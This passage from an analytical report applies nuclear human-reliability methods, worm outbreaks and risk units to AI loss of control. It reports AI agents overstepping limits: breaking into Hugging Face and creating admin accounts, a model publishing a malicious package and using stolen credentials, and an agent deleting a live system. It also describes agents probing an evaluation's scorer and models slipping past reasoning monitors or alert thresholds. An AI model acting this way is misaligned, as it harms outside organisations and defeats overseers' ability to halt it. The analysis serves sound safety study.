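Faster warning is possible. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training and told the New South Wales government about another intrusion within 48 hours. This is only one case, and the company was already under public pressure over its earlier delay.

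### Windows that never closed

Neither incident was a permanent loss of control. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's computers, and OpenAI could end their runs. It also removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created, and Hugging Face rebuilt the servers they had compromised. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes a finding that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, apparently related to the evaluation's challenges and solutions.

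Both cases therefore provide evidence about how long people take to respond, but little about how long they have. If the Hugging Face agents had been on course to become irrecoverable, the 8.5 days without a permanent loss of control would be some evidence against very short windows. If the window were exponentially distributed with a mean below 2.8 days, the chance of it lasting 8.5 days would be below 5%.

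But the agents may not have been on that course. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents' main aim seemed to be learning how the evaluation's scorer worked. An agent trying to pass a test has no particular reason to keep running after the test ends, so its behaviour reveals little about how long humans would have to respond to a system whose goal is to keep running.

The Medicare case shows how much the outcome depends on the average window, which is unknown. If a system did try to become irrecoverable and nobody noticed for 54 days, people would respond too late more than 99% of the time with an average window of 10 days, but only about 14% of the time with an average of one year.

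### Losses with no deadline

People usually notice an abrupt failure. *Signals in the Noise* describes an incident in December 2025 in which an Amazon Web Services coding agent, asked to fix a routine bug, deleted and rebuilt a live system and caused a 13-hour outage. The same paper warns of a slower process, with no such event to alert people. As agents prove useful, their operators check the results less carefully, lose track of what the agents have done, and gradually hand over decisions they did not mean to hand over.

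An AI risk measure should not leave out slow losses the way LERF leaves out slow releases, because having years to respond protects nobody if people do not use them. A slow loss still fits the inequality D + C + A > L, because the response takes longer than even a long window or never starts.

In practice, nobody knows when the response period begins. The evidence of a gradual handover is mostly in how people behave, so monitoring only the agent would miss it. *Signals in the Noise* suggests checking purchasing records, budgets and regulatory filings for signs that an institution has gradually become dependent on AI. It rates these sources as easy to obtain but only moderately informative, and says that public sources cannot detect a loss of control in real time. Outside observers may also see less as organisations move agents from cloud services to their own machines.

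An organisation can instead measure how long recovery would take if it started today. Somani and colleagues recommend that developers run regular exercises to check their procedures for escalating an incident, and organisations that depend on AI could run similar exercises for replacing it. Suppose a hospital group could replace its AI scheduling system in 10 days, but the replacement time doubles every year as staff forget how to do the work. With T at 90 days, the loss becomes irrecoverable after about three years and two months, even if the system's behaviour never changes.

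If the group rehearsed once a year and raised an alarm only when replacement took more than 90 days, the alarm would go off after four years, ten months after replacement time had passed that limit. With a threshold of 45 days, the alarm would go off after three years, when replacement still took 80 days. As long as replacement time no more than doubles between rehearsals, an alarm at 45 days will always go off before the limit is passed. Rehearsing every six months would let the group raise the threshold to about 64 days, but it would also interrupt the hospitals' work twice as often.

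## The reliability of human decisions to halt or retrain

People can have enough time to stop an AI system and still fail, because they miss the warning, misread it or decide to let the system run. Nuclear analysts estimate the probability of such failures with human reliability analysis (HRA). They put the result at a fork in the event tree, as they do with the probability that a generator fails to start.

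### How HRA produces a number

Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann set out the best-known method, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), in Sandia National Laboratories' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications* (1983). The analyst breaks a job into small tasks, such as reading a gauge or opening a valve, and gives each one a human error probability. The analyst then adjusts these probabilities for performance-shaping factors such as stress, training and the quality of written procedures.

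A draft of the handbook that the NRC released for comment in October 1980 gives the example of a technician who takes a backup diesel generator out of service each week to test it. If he forgets to put it back in service one time in 100, and an inspector overlooks the mistake one time in 10, the generator stays out of service after one test in 1,000.

SPAR-H, a simpler method from 2005, starts from a standard error probability and multiplies it according to eight factors that affect performance. The standard probability of error in carrying out an action is 0.1%. If an analyst judged that a shortage of time made an error ten times as likely and that poor procedures made it another five times as likely, the probability would rise to 5%. Yang and Park (2026) take the 0.1% figure from SPAR-H for their calculations in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*.

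IDHEAS-ECA, the current method of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), focuses more on how people think. It divides a human action into five functions: detecting a cue, understanding what it means, deciding what to do, carrying out the decision, and coordinating between teams. The action fails if any function it requires fails. The analyst assesses 20 factors that influence performance, including noise, heat, staffing, fatigue and how familiar the situation is.

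IDHEAS-ECA also separates making a mistake from running out of time:

overall probability of failure = 1 − (1 − P_c)(1 − P_t)

Here P_c is the probability that people fail in one of the five functions however long the response window stays open. P_t is the probability that the action takes longer than the time available before the window closes.

### An invented decision to halt

Suppose a developer's monitors record signs that a model in service is hiding its actions. The staff have a 5% chance of failing to notice. If they notice, the managers have a 20% chance of failing to order a halt, and if the order comes, the engineers have a 1% chance of failing to carry it out. The probability that the halt fails is:

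1 − (0.95 × 0.80 × 0.99) ≈ 25%

| Step | Chance of failure | Overall failure if the developer halves this chance |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 5% | 23% |
| Decide | 20% | 15% |
| Act | 1% | 24% |

A more reliable off switch would make almost no difference to this developer. If there were also a 10% chance that a correct response came too late, the overall probability of failure would be about 32%.

The "decide" step combines two of the NRC's functions, because managers may fail to understand the evidence or may understand it and choose badly. It probably also involves coordination, since the people who read the logs rarely have the authority to take a product out of service.

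A decision to retrain is harder to get right than a decision to halt. Engineers can see that a halted model has stopped, but a retrained model may still have the fault and pass the test that exposed it. *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, an essay by a former ExxonMobil engineer that the AI safety non-profit MIRI published in December 2025, applies the industrial distinction between evident and hidden failures. An evident failure shows up in normal operation, like a flat tyre on a moving car, while a hidden one goes unnoticed until someone needs the part, like a flat spare. The essay warns that training a model to pass tests for deception can also teach it to deceive more skilfully, which turns an evident failure into a hidden one.

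Suppose retraining leaves the fault in place 30% of the time and the test then misses it 20% of the time. The developer would unknowingly put a faulty model back into service in 6% of cases. If engineers had trained the model on that test, and the test now missed 60% of remaining faults, the figure would be 18%. Keeping one test out of training would help, provided nobody used its results to guide the next round.

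### Why a second approver helps less than expected

A developer might try to make halting more reliable by giving two people the power to order it. If each fails to order a needed halt 10% of the time and their failures are independent, both fail only 1% of the time. But their failures may not be independent, because if one person misreads a report, the other may well misread it too.

THERP has five levels of dependence for this problem. In the formulas below, k is the probability that the second person fails when the first person's failure has no influence on them, here 10%.

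| Dependence | Second approver's chance of failure if the first has failed | Both fail | At least one fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k = 10% | 1% | 19% |
| Low | (1 + 19k) ÷ 20 = 14.5% | 1.5% | 18.6% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k) ÷ 7 = 23% | 2.3% | 17.7% |
| High | (1 + k) ÷ 2 = 55% | 5.5% | 14.5% |
| Complete | 100% | 10% | 10% |

Under high dependence, the second approver cuts the failure rate from 10% to 5.5%, about half the reduction an independent approver would give.

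The last column applies if a halt needs both signatures. Adding a second approver then makes a failure to halt more likely at every level of dependence except complete dependence, where it makes no difference. A company that requires two senior people to agree before it interrupts a profitable product has made halting less reliable, even if it introduced the rule as an extra check.

The 1980 draft advises analysts to assume more dependence between people who are similar in status, training and responsibility, and between tasks that are close together in time and place. When in doubt, analysts should choose the higher level of dependence. Two executives who read the same summary in the same meeting would be highly dependent. An outside reviewer who examined the original logs before hearing the executives' views would be closer to independent. The draft also mentions negative dependence, in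 which one person's failure makes another's less likely, and gives rivalry between workers as a possible cause. It mostly sets this aside because people in nuclear plants usually cooperate. A developer could try to create negative dependence by rewarding the second approver for finding mistakes in the first one's reasoning.

Yang and Park point out that THERP assigned the percentages in these formulas without documented evidence and recommended revising them as data became available, yet analysts have used them unchanged for over 40 years. Yang and Park's own estimates come from student operators starting up a simulated reactor. Across eight pairs of actions, the weight on complete dependence ranged from about 20% to 100%, compared with 50% in the formula for high dependence. With weights in that range, the probability that both approvers fail would be between 2.8% and 10%.

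These results are preliminary. Each estimate rests on 12 to 16 trials and one or two joint failures. All eight pairs had at least one joint failure, so the list includes no pair that suggests zero dependence. The experiment measured successive actions by one person, not judgements by two people.

A developer could use Yang and Park's method to measure dependence in its own drills:

weight on complete dependence = (m − wk) ÷ (w(1 − k))

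where w is the number of drills in which the first approver fails and m is the number in which both fail. Suppose the first approver fails in 10 of 100 drills and the second also fails in 4 of those 10. With k at 10%, the weight is (4 − 1) ÷ (10 × 0.9), or about 33%, between moderate and high dependence. The developer would have to measure k separately, by giving second approvers the same evidence without telling them what anyone else had decided.

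### Do the methods transfer to executives?

The NRC intends IDHEAS-ECA for nuclear plants and any other engineered system in which humans have a role, which would include a data centre. Analysts have already extended the older methods beyond routine control-room work. *Application of SPAR-H Method in Level 2 PSA-HRA* applies SPAR-H to the guidelines that plant staff use in severe accidents. Staff in a severe accident have to choose between imperfect options, so their work is more like responding to an AI emergency than a weekly generator test is. But applying a method in a new setting does not show that its estimates are accurate there.

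Swain and Guttmann wrote in their 1980 draft handbook that many of the error probabilities rested on their own judgement or on data from loosely related tasks. They were most confident about routine work that follows rules, and they described applications to unusual situations as highly speculative. They quoted the Danish researcher Jens Rasmussen, who compared such a handbook to a surgery manual for a ship's captain, useful for many things but no substitute for a surgeon.

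A more basic difficulty is that THERP deals with trained people who "intend to do the correct thing" and sometimes fail. A nuclear operator who skips a step has made an error by the plant's own standards, but an executive has not made this kind of error if they read the warning correctly and keep the model running because a competitor is about to release a better one. None of the 20 factors in IDHEAS-ECA is the financial cost of a halt. An analyst could include that cost under "organizational factors", but there is no reason to think the NRC's weights for that factor reflect a choice like the executive's.

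The analyst should therefore divide the 20% chance of failing to decide by cause. Suppose managers misread the evidence 5% of the time and knowingly refuse to halt 15% of the time. If better training and clearer reports halved the misreadings, the overall failure rate would fall only from 25% to about 22%. HRA offers some guidance on misreadings. For refusals, an analyst would have to look at who has authority to halt a system and what they would lose by doing so.

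Drills could supply some of the missing data, but only slowly. If managers failed to order a halt in 10 of 50 realistic drills, the 95% confidence interval for the true failure rate would run from about 10% to 34%. Participants also lose nothing by deciding to halt in a drill, so managers who pass every drill might still hesitate to halt a real product.

### Shutdowns that came late

The 1988 fire on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, shows how people can hesitate even when the danger is visible. The disaster began with an explosion on July 6 and killed 167 people. Two other platforms, Claymore and Tartan, kept sending oil through connected pipelines after the fire began. Lord Cullen's public inquiry criticised their managers for not stopping production sooner, because the pressure from their oil helped feed the fire.

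The managers knew about the fire and had the equipment to stop production, so in the NRC's terms the failure was in understanding or deciding, not in detection. They were on different platforms from the people in danger. An AI developer may be in a similar position if its model is doing damage on another company's computers. However, stopping production earlier would not have prevented the first explosion, and the case does not provide an error rate for such decisions.

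The MIRI essay suggests that reluctance to halt is common in heavy industry. According to the essay, oil and gas companies might shut down a whole plant if they could not reduce an extreme risk even temporarily, but they typically try every other option first, "often including motivated reasoning". This is one engineer's experience, not a survey, but oil and gas companies have far more practice at shutdowns than AI developers do.

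OpenAI's failure also came after detection, when it let its evaluation run continue despite the alert of June 27, 2026. Staff had the alert but did not understand what the agents were doing, so a faster alarm would not have helped.

The public knows about the June decision only because the later attack led OpenAI to publish a report. If the agents had stopped by themselves, the decision to let them run would probably have stayed private. Companies have reasons to announce a halt, since it can show caution or explain a delay, but few reasons to announce that they considered halting and decided against it.

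A tally of published halts can make developers look much more reliable than they are. Suppose developers face 40 situations in a year that call for a halt. They halt in 30 and publish 24 of those decisions, but publish only one of the 10 cases in which they continued. The public record would show 24 halts in 25 cases, or 96%, when the true rate was 75%. An outside analyst would need a log of every alert above an agreed severity, including those that staff dismissed, to correct for this.

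### Automatic stopping rules

A developer can rely less on decisions made under pressure by agreeing in advance what will trigger a halt. OpenAI's new rule for severe alerts partly does this, because hesitation now leads to a pause unless staff can quickly show that the alert is false. If half of the 20% chance of failing to decide came from hesitation and half from wrongly dismissing the alert, the rule would cut the overall failure rate in the invented example from 25% to 15%. If software stopped the model without waiting for anyone, and was as reliable as the monitors and engineers in that example, the rate would be 6%.

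Software also stops harmless work. Suppose a developer has 10,000 runs a year, of which 10 are dangerous. Its monitor flags 95% of the dangerous runs and 1% of the harmless ones, which makes about 100 false alarms. Staff who review the alerts stop 80% of the dangerous runs they see and 10% of the harmless ones. Suppose also that the strongest alerts cover 8 of the dangerous runs but only 10 of the harmless ones.

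| Policy | Dangerous runs stopped, out of 10 | Harmless runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Staff judge every alert | 7.6 | 10 |
| Every alert stops the run | 9.5 | 100 |
| Strong alerts stop the run, and staff judge the rest | 9.2 | 19 |

Stopping on every alert catches 1.9 more dangerous runs than leaving every decision to staff, but it also interrupts 90 more harmless ones, or about 47 for each extra dangerous run caught. If each interruption cost $50,000, the rule would be worth having only if stopping a dangerous run prevented more than about $2.4 million of damage. The mixed policy achieves most of the benefit with about a tenth of the extra interruptions. A developer could lower the cost further by making the automatic response a short pause that staff can reverse, and leaving full shutdowns to people.

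These figures apply only if dangerous runs do not adapt to the rule. A model that had learned what triggers a strong alert might stay just below the threshold, and the outcome would then depend on human judgement again. Keeping the exact triggers out of the training data and out of reach of the model's tools would make this harder.

Frequent false alarms also tempt staff to switch the stopping mechanism off, and this failure can stay hidden until the mechanism is tested or needed. THERP's generator example shows how to estimate the share of time the mechanism would be off by accident. Suppose engineers disable the automatic stop once a month for a test and forget to restore it one time in 100, and a colleague checking their work misses the mistake one time in 10. If the next test always reveals the mistake, the stop is out of service 0.1% of the time. If only a yearly inspection reveals it,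 the figure is about 0.65%.

That calculation leaves out deliberate changes to the rule, which may be more common. Managers who would hesitate to halt a profitable model could also raise the threshold or suspend the rule before a launch. Anthropic removed its earlier pledge to pause, which shows that a company can rewrite its own commitments. A developer could make weakening the rule harder by requiring an outside party's consent, while still letting staff tighten it on their own.

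## What escaped computer worms show about recovery

A developer can halt an AI system most easily while it runs on the developer's own machines. No AI system on record has spread beyond everyone's control, so evidence about what happens after that point must come from other software. The closest match is the computer worm, a program that copies itself between machines without human help. Several worms spread beyond the control of the people who released them, and investigators documented what it took to regain control.

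### Three outbreaks

Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm onto the internet on November 2, 1988. According to *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit ruling that upheld his criminal conviction, he wanted to show how weak computer security was. He meant the worm to use little computing time and go unnoticed, so he designed it to skip any computer that already held a copy. But he worried that defenders would fake the "already infected" signal, so he made the worm ignore it one time in seven. He badly underestimated how often the signal would come up. Because of this precaution against removal, copies piled up until machines crashed, which made the worm conspicuous.

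Morris and a friend then sent an anonymous message explaining how to kill the worm, but it arrived too late because the worm had clogged the network. *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by GAO, the US Congress's auditors, describes how university computer experts did most of the recovery work. The first sites noticed the worm at 9 p.m. on a Wednesday, and it had infected thousands of computers by early the next morning. Researchers at Berkeley had posted repairs by late Thursday night, and most sites were clear by Friday evening. Many sites had protected themselves by disconnecting from the internet, which also made it harder to pass on the repairs. Some stayed offline for as long as a week, according to *The Morris Worm*, an FBI account of the case.

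Even the size of this outbreak is uncertain. The press reported 6,000 infected computers, about a tenth of the internet at the time, but that figure was extrapolated from an estimate for MIT alone. A Harvard researcher who questioned users put the number at 1,000 to 3,000 and the losses at $100,000 to $10 million. The $100,000 figure looks too low, because two government laboratories alone estimated their combined losses at $172,500.

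Slammer, which appeared on January 25, 2003, was far faster. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) found that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds at first. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), by the same researchers, reports that it reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within 10 minutes and infected at least 75,000. Nobody has found out who wrote it or why. It had no instructions to damage anything, but its traffic overloaded networks, causing disruptions that included cancelled flights and failed cash machines.

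Many network administrators began filtering out Slammer's traffic within an hour. The filters relieved the congestion but did not limit the spread, because the worm had already infected almost every vulnerable machine. Clearing a machine was easy. A specialist quoted by IT World Canada says that people could restart the server, install the patch Microsoft had published the previous summer, or close the connection the worm used.

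Conficker followed in late 2008, about four years after the period that *Know Your Enemy* (Leder and Werner, 2009) calls the big years for worms. It disabled security updates and anti-virus protection on Windows computers and joined them into a botnet, a group of hijacked machines that its operators control remotely. Elektor Magazine's *Abandoned Zombies Haunt the Net* (2015) reports that criminals used Conficker in 2009 to sell fake anti-virus software, and that police made arrests in 2011.

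About two dozen technology companies, together with universities and institutes, formed the Conficker Working Group and blocked the internet addresses through which the worm's operators would have sent commands. *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010) describes a containment effort of nearly a year. The group cut the operators off but could not disinfect the millions of computers that already had the worm. Infosecurity Magazine's *Conficker creator confounded, but infections remain, says working group* quotes the group's chairman, Rodney Joffe, as saying "The operation was a complete success, but the patient died". *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) reports that nearly a million machines still carried the worm six years after the group took over the command channel.

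| | Morris worm, 1988 | Slammer, 2003 | Conficker, 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author's aim | Show that security was weak | Unknown | Build a botnet |
| Machines infected | 1,000 to 6,000 | At least 75,000 | Millions |
| Who limited the harm | University experts | Network administrators | A coalition of companies and universities |
| Time to contain the harm | Two days at most sites | About an hour at many sites | Nearly a year |
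| Cost | $100,000 to $10 million | No agreed total | No agreed total |
| Copies left | Gone from most sites in two days | Easy to remove from each machine | Nearly a million after six years |

### What "out of control" can mean

All three worms were out of control in some sense, but "out of control" can mean that the author cannot recall the program, that defenders cannot stop the harm, or that nobody can remove every copy.

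Authors easily lose the ability to recall a worm, and these three lost it in different ways. Morris tried to stop his worm and failed. Slammer's 376 bytes held little besides the code for finding its next victim, so its author probably had no way to recall it. Conficker's operators could send it commands until defenders deliberately cut them off.

None of these worms' creators ended the outbreak. A risk measure that counted a loss as irrecoverable whenever a developer could not recall its own system would include the Morris worm, even though other people cleared it from most sites in two days. This supports considering everyone who could act, not only the developer, when judging whether a loss is irrecoverable.

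The harm was usually temporary, but these three cases make the defenders' task look easier than it is because none of the worms destroyed data. A program that does can cause permanent damage even if defenders contain it quickly. SpaceDaily quotes Nicholas Weaver, one of the researchers who analysed Slammer, as saying that a slightly larger version could have erased the hard drives of infected machines. NotPetya, which spread in 2017, scrambled the data on the computers it reached, and stopping the spread did not bring the data back.

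Slammer was also unusually easy to filter, because it used a network port that few important services needed. Moore and colleagues note that if it had used the same port as web traffic, blocking it could have done more harm than the worm did. Defenders might then have reasonably decided not to block it, even though blocking would have been effective.

Complete removal is the hardest of the three. In the median country that Asghari and colleagues studied, the number of machines infected with Conficker fell by about 37% a year, halving roughly every 18 months. At that rate, a million infected machines would take about 30 years to fall to one. Some of the decline may not have been deliberate, since people also replaced old computers or upgraded their operating systems.

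Society tolerated the leftover copies because they could no longer receive commands. Asghari and colleagues suggest that some internet providers judged the disarmed botnet too small a threat to be worth cleaning up. But the leftovers were not harmless, because a computer with its security updates switched off is easy for other attackers to infect. The same study found that some of the machines were also infected by another botnet, GameOver Zeus.

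Whether Conficker was an irrecoverable loss therefore depends on whether recovery requires removing every copy or only containing the worm. The Working Group contained it in about a year, but copies remained after six years. If every copy had to be removed, the loss would count as irrecoverable at any plausible probability threshold. The definition of irrecoverable loss for AI requires only containment, so Conficker would count as recovered under it, but only for as long as someone keeps blocking the addresses.

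### A package that ran on 15 systems

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed a case that falls somewhere between a worm and an escaped model. It had reviewed 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests after OpenAI announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that three Anthropic models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration at an outside testing partner had left the connection open.

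In one of these incidents, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public registry that programmers use to install Python software. The registry's automatic security checks removed the package after about an hour. Fifteen systems downloaded and ran it, including one that belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure.

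Like a worm, the package ran on strangers' machines without its developer's knowledge, but it did not copy itself, and each of the 15 systems had to download it. The model had made the package but stayed where it was, and Anthropic found no attempt by any of the models to copy themselves out. The worst-case number of copies of the package was small.

The response resembled the one to Slammer. The registry stopped the package without knowing who had made it. Anthropic could have stopped the model, but it learned of the incidents only when it began its review on July 23. Removing the package could not undo the theft of the credentials. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the time of the disclosure had noticed the intrusion on its own.

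Anthropic at first called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, since the models seemed to believe that they were in a simulation. It revised that view in September, after researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run and made it clearer that the internet was real. This did not meaningfully change the model's behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness, and METR has agreed to investigate independently. All the models were still pursuing the test they had been given, so the case is weak evidence of how hard it would be to recover a system that was trying to survive.

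### Building a base rate

A base rate is the number of times something has happened divided by the number of opportunities it had to happen. Analysts often use base rates when they cannot model an event in detail. Computer worms seem to provide a base rate for software that escapes its makers, though the rate depends heavily on what counts as an opportunity.

The technical studies above mention seven worms up to 2008: the Morris worm, Code Red, Nimda, Slammer, Blaster, Sasser and Conficker. At least one, Conficker, still had a very large number of copies six years later. None of the seven left defenders permanently unable to stop disruption on the original scale. The table divides these counts by three different denominators. The figure of 1,000 worms released is invented, because nobody has a full count.

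| Denominator | Large numbers of copies left after six years (at least 1 case) | Disruption nobody could ever stop (0 cases), 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 7 worms that spread widely | 14% per worm | 35% per worm |
| 20 years, from 1988 to 2008 | 0.05 a year | 0.15 a year |
| 1,000 worms released | 0.1% per release | 0.3% per release |

The upper limits assume that the cases are independent and that the risk is constant. Seven cases might include no unstoppable disruption even if each worm had a one-in-three chance of causing it.

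These denominators also give different forecasts. Suppose an analyst expects two AI systems a year to spread as widely as those worms did. The rate per widespread worm gives about 0.29 long-lasting infestations a year, nearly six times the historical yearly rate of 0.05. The forecasts differ because the seven worms appeared only about once every three years. A yearly rate is a good guide only if opportunities for such infestations remain about as frequent as they were in the past.

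The estimated rate of outbreaks also depends on which years are counted. Slammer, Blaster and Sasser all appeared in 2003 and 2004, a rate of 1.5 a year, but the list has none for the next three years. Counting from the first famous outbreak to the last also makes the rate slightly too high, because both ends of the period were chosen for having an event.

Survivorship bias can distort the result in either direction. Researchers rarely name or study worms that infected a few machines and died out, so a list of famous worms exaggerates the chance that any given release will last. The list also omits worms that hid well enough to go unnoticed, which makes it understate that chance. GAO reports that experts thought a slightly improved Morris worm could have gone undetected for weeks. Moore and colleagues warn that a worm like Slammer could stop sending traffic after 10 minutes and lie dormant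 on more than 75,000 machines, many of which people might never identify. If just five such worms had spread unnoticed and were still in place, the share of widespread worms that left lasting copies would rise from 1 in 7 to 6 in 12.

Anthropic's review is valuable because the number of runs it covered is known, so a rate can be calculated. It found three incidents in 141,006 runs, or about one in 47,000. In August the company found a fourth, from January 2026, which its earlier search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million records from many kinds of training and testing, found nothing else as serious, and published the results in September. Four incidents in 481 million records is about one in 120 million, more than 2,500 times lower than the original rate.

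Neither rate measures the chance that a model will attack real systems when it has the opportunity. Calculating that chance would require knowing how many tests had an open internet connection, and the rate among those tests could be much higher than one in 47,000. The four incidents are also not independent, because they all took place in environments built by the same partner. Both counts also leave out some cases. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* notes that the UK AI Security Institute reported unauthorised actions by Mythos 5 in the institute's own tests, where the model had internet access by design.

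A rate for one model may not hold for the next. In a simulated version of the package incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about this improvement because the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

### Are worms the right reference class for AI?

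Computer worms are a reasonable reference class for escaped AI systems, meaning a set of past cases similar enough to learn from. They ran on other people's machines, crossed borders within hours or minutes, and forced organisations with no common authority to respond together. An outbreak of AI systems would involve many of the same network administrators, software companies and poorly maintained computers.

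Size is the most obvious difference. A model with 27 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 54 gigabytes, about 140 million times as much as Slammer. Copying it over a 100-megabit-a-second connection, which Slammer's fastest hosts had, would take 72 minutes. Slammer infected more than 90% of the vulnerable machines on the internet in about 10 minutes. On a 10-gigabit connection, copying the model would take only 43 seconds, so size alone is weak protection inside a modern data centre.

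The Conficker worm survived on home computers whose owners never noticed it. Running copies of a large model should be harder to overlook, because they need scarce, powerful processors that somebody pays for and probably watches. Stored copies are easier to miss, because 54 gigabytes of weights fits on an ordinary hard disk. Conficker is therefore a better guide to how long stolen weights might survive than to how long an AI system might keep running.

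A scarcity of vulnerable machines may protect less than it seems to if a system can search for them quickly. Attackers once thought that populations of 20,000 vulnerable machines or fewer were too small for a worm that picked its targets at random. Moore and colleagues calculated that a worm as fast as Slammer could infect such a population in under an hour.

At the median rate of decline in the Conficker clean-up data, an infected machine stayed infected for a little over two years on average. If people removed copies of an AI system no faster than that, each copy would have to produce only one new copy about every two years to keep the population steady. Defenders would presumably work much harder against an active system than against a disarmed botnet, but removal can be this slow once the emergency seems to be over.

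The largest difference between these worms and an AI system is that the AI system might change its own methods without waiting for an author. Every copy of the Morris worm had the same weaknesses, so a repair that worked at Berkeley worked elsewhere. Conficker took nearly a year to contain instead of days, partly because its authors released new versions. It also infected far more machines, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the extra time was due to adaptation. Mythos 5 showed a limited form of adaptation when it had trouble publishing its package and tried one alternative after another until something worked.

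Slammer's traffic looked the same to every filter, but a model can mislead the tools that monitor it. When Anthropic tested its new monitors on records of the incidents, those that read the models' reasoning missed the Mythos 5 case because that reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Anthropic's new live blocking monitors reliably caught such behaviour.

The speed of worms and AI systems is a reason to use automatic defences against both. Moore and colleagues called for such defences after concluding that administrators could not respond to a worm like Slammer in time. In 2026, the Python registry's automatic defence removed Anthropic's package in about an hour, which limited it to 15 systems, but an hour would have been far too slow against Slammer.

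People can live with copies of a worm they cannot eradicate, but this reassuring lesson is the one that transfers least well to AI. Leftover Conficker infections were tolerable because the worm depended on commands from its operators, which defenders could cut off in one place. A copy of a capable model's weights contains most of what it needs to choose its own actions, so blocking its developer or original operator would not make it harmless. Defenders would have to keep every remaining copy away from suitable hardware or accept the risk that someone eventually runs one.

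## Units and tolerable frequencies

The historical rate of lasting infestation by computer worms is either 14% per widespread worm or 0.05 a year, depending on the denominator. A limit on irrecoverable loss of control over AI also needs a denominator, and developers who have to meet it will care which one a regulator picks.

Other industries set limits per unit of dangerous activity, such as per flight-hour in aviation and per reactor-year in nuclear power (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*). The unit affects how strict a number looks. American aviation rules allow failures that would prevent a safe landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours. If airlines flew 50 million hours a year, that would still permit one such failure every 20 years.

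### One risk in five units

Suppose each of ten similar developers has a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of irrecoverably losing control of a system. Each carries out 20 training runs a year, keeps five models in service and performs 10²⁸ arithmetic operations.

| Denominator | The same risk | How to lower the figure without lowering the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Training run | 1 in 200,000 | Count small trial runs |
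| Model-year | 1 in 50,000 | Give versions of one model separate names |
| Developer-year | 1 in 10,000 | Move risky work to a subsidiary or contractor |
| 10²⁷ operations | 1 in 100,000 | Run more harmless workloads |
| Calendar year, whole industry | 1 in 1,000 | Leave out developers that do not report |

The average risk per training run can be low even when some runs are dangerous. If one very large run has a risk of 1 in 1,000 and 999 small runs have almost none, the average is about one in a million. A per-run figure also leaves out losses of control after deployment, unless the analyst assigns them to the run that produced the model.

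A developer could get around a limit per model-year by splitting one model into several products. Suppose the limit is 1 in 100,000 and a model has a risk of 1 in 20,000. The developer could sell it as five regional products, each with a fifth of the customers. On paper, each product would have a risk of 1 in 100,000 and meet the limit, but the total risk would be the same. A regulator could prevent this by treating every version built from the same base weights as one model.

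A limit per developer-year is harder to evade, since regulators can treat a parent company and its subsidiaries as one developer. But the total risk it permits grows with the number of developers, and a start-up gets the same limit as a company a thousand times larger.

If the limit is set per unit of computing, the permitted risk grows as fast as computing use. If the industry's use of computing doubled every year, the permitted risk would be 32 times as high after five years. This unit also penalises efficiency, because a developer that learned to train the same model with half the computing would double its reported risk per unit. Koessler and colleagues consider training computing a very imperfect proxy for risk and would use it only to pick out models for closer scrutiny.

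The figure for the whole industry in a calendar year is closest to what the public cares about, since people harmed by a loss of control have little reason to care which company caused it. But no single company is responsible for the total, so the most workable arrangement is probably a yearly limit for the industry that a regulator divides among developers.

Yearly figures can still be misleading when harm is slow to appear. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a 12-month period would suit companies' business cycle, but warn that it would exclude harm that takes longer. Suppose a developer releases one model a year, and each model adds a 1 in 50,000 chance of loss in each of its first five years. The developer's yearly risk is 1 in 50,000 in the first year but 1 in 10,000 from the fifth year onwards. A regulator that considered only the first year of the first release would miss four-fifths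 of that model's risk.

### Losses that can happen only once

A yearly frequency suits events that can recur. After a large release from one reactor, other reactors keep running and could also have releases. Some losses of control over AI could recur too, because people who had permanently lost control of one chess program could lose control of another. But humanity could permanently lose power to AI systems only once.

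The clearer measure for such a loss is its probability over a stated period. If the yearly rate λ is constant, then:

probability of a loss within T years = 1 − e^(−λT)

A rate of 0.3 a year gives an expected three losses of control in a decade, which makes no sense for a takeover that can happen only once. The formula gives a 95% chance of a takeover within the decade. At low rates, the expected number and the probability are almost equal. A rate of 1 in 1,000 a year gives 0.01 expected losses in a decade and a probability of just under 1%.

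Stating a period also makes the analyst consider whether the rate will change. At a constant 1 in 10,000 a year, the risk over a decade is 0.1%. If the rate started there and doubled every year as systems became more capable, the risk over the decade would be about 10%.

A probability is hard to interpret without a time period. *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance of AI causing catastrophic harm to humanity at 25%, and that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, put it at 10%. At a constant rate, 25% is about 2.8% a year over ten years, but about 0.3% a year over a century. Carlsmith did give a period. In 2021 he made public an estimate of about 5% by 2070, which is about 1 in 950 a year at a constant rate. In 2022 he raised it to more than 10%, which is over 1 in 500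 a year.

### Adding up developers

If ten developers each have an independent 1 in 10,000 chance a year of losing control, the chance that at least one does so is:

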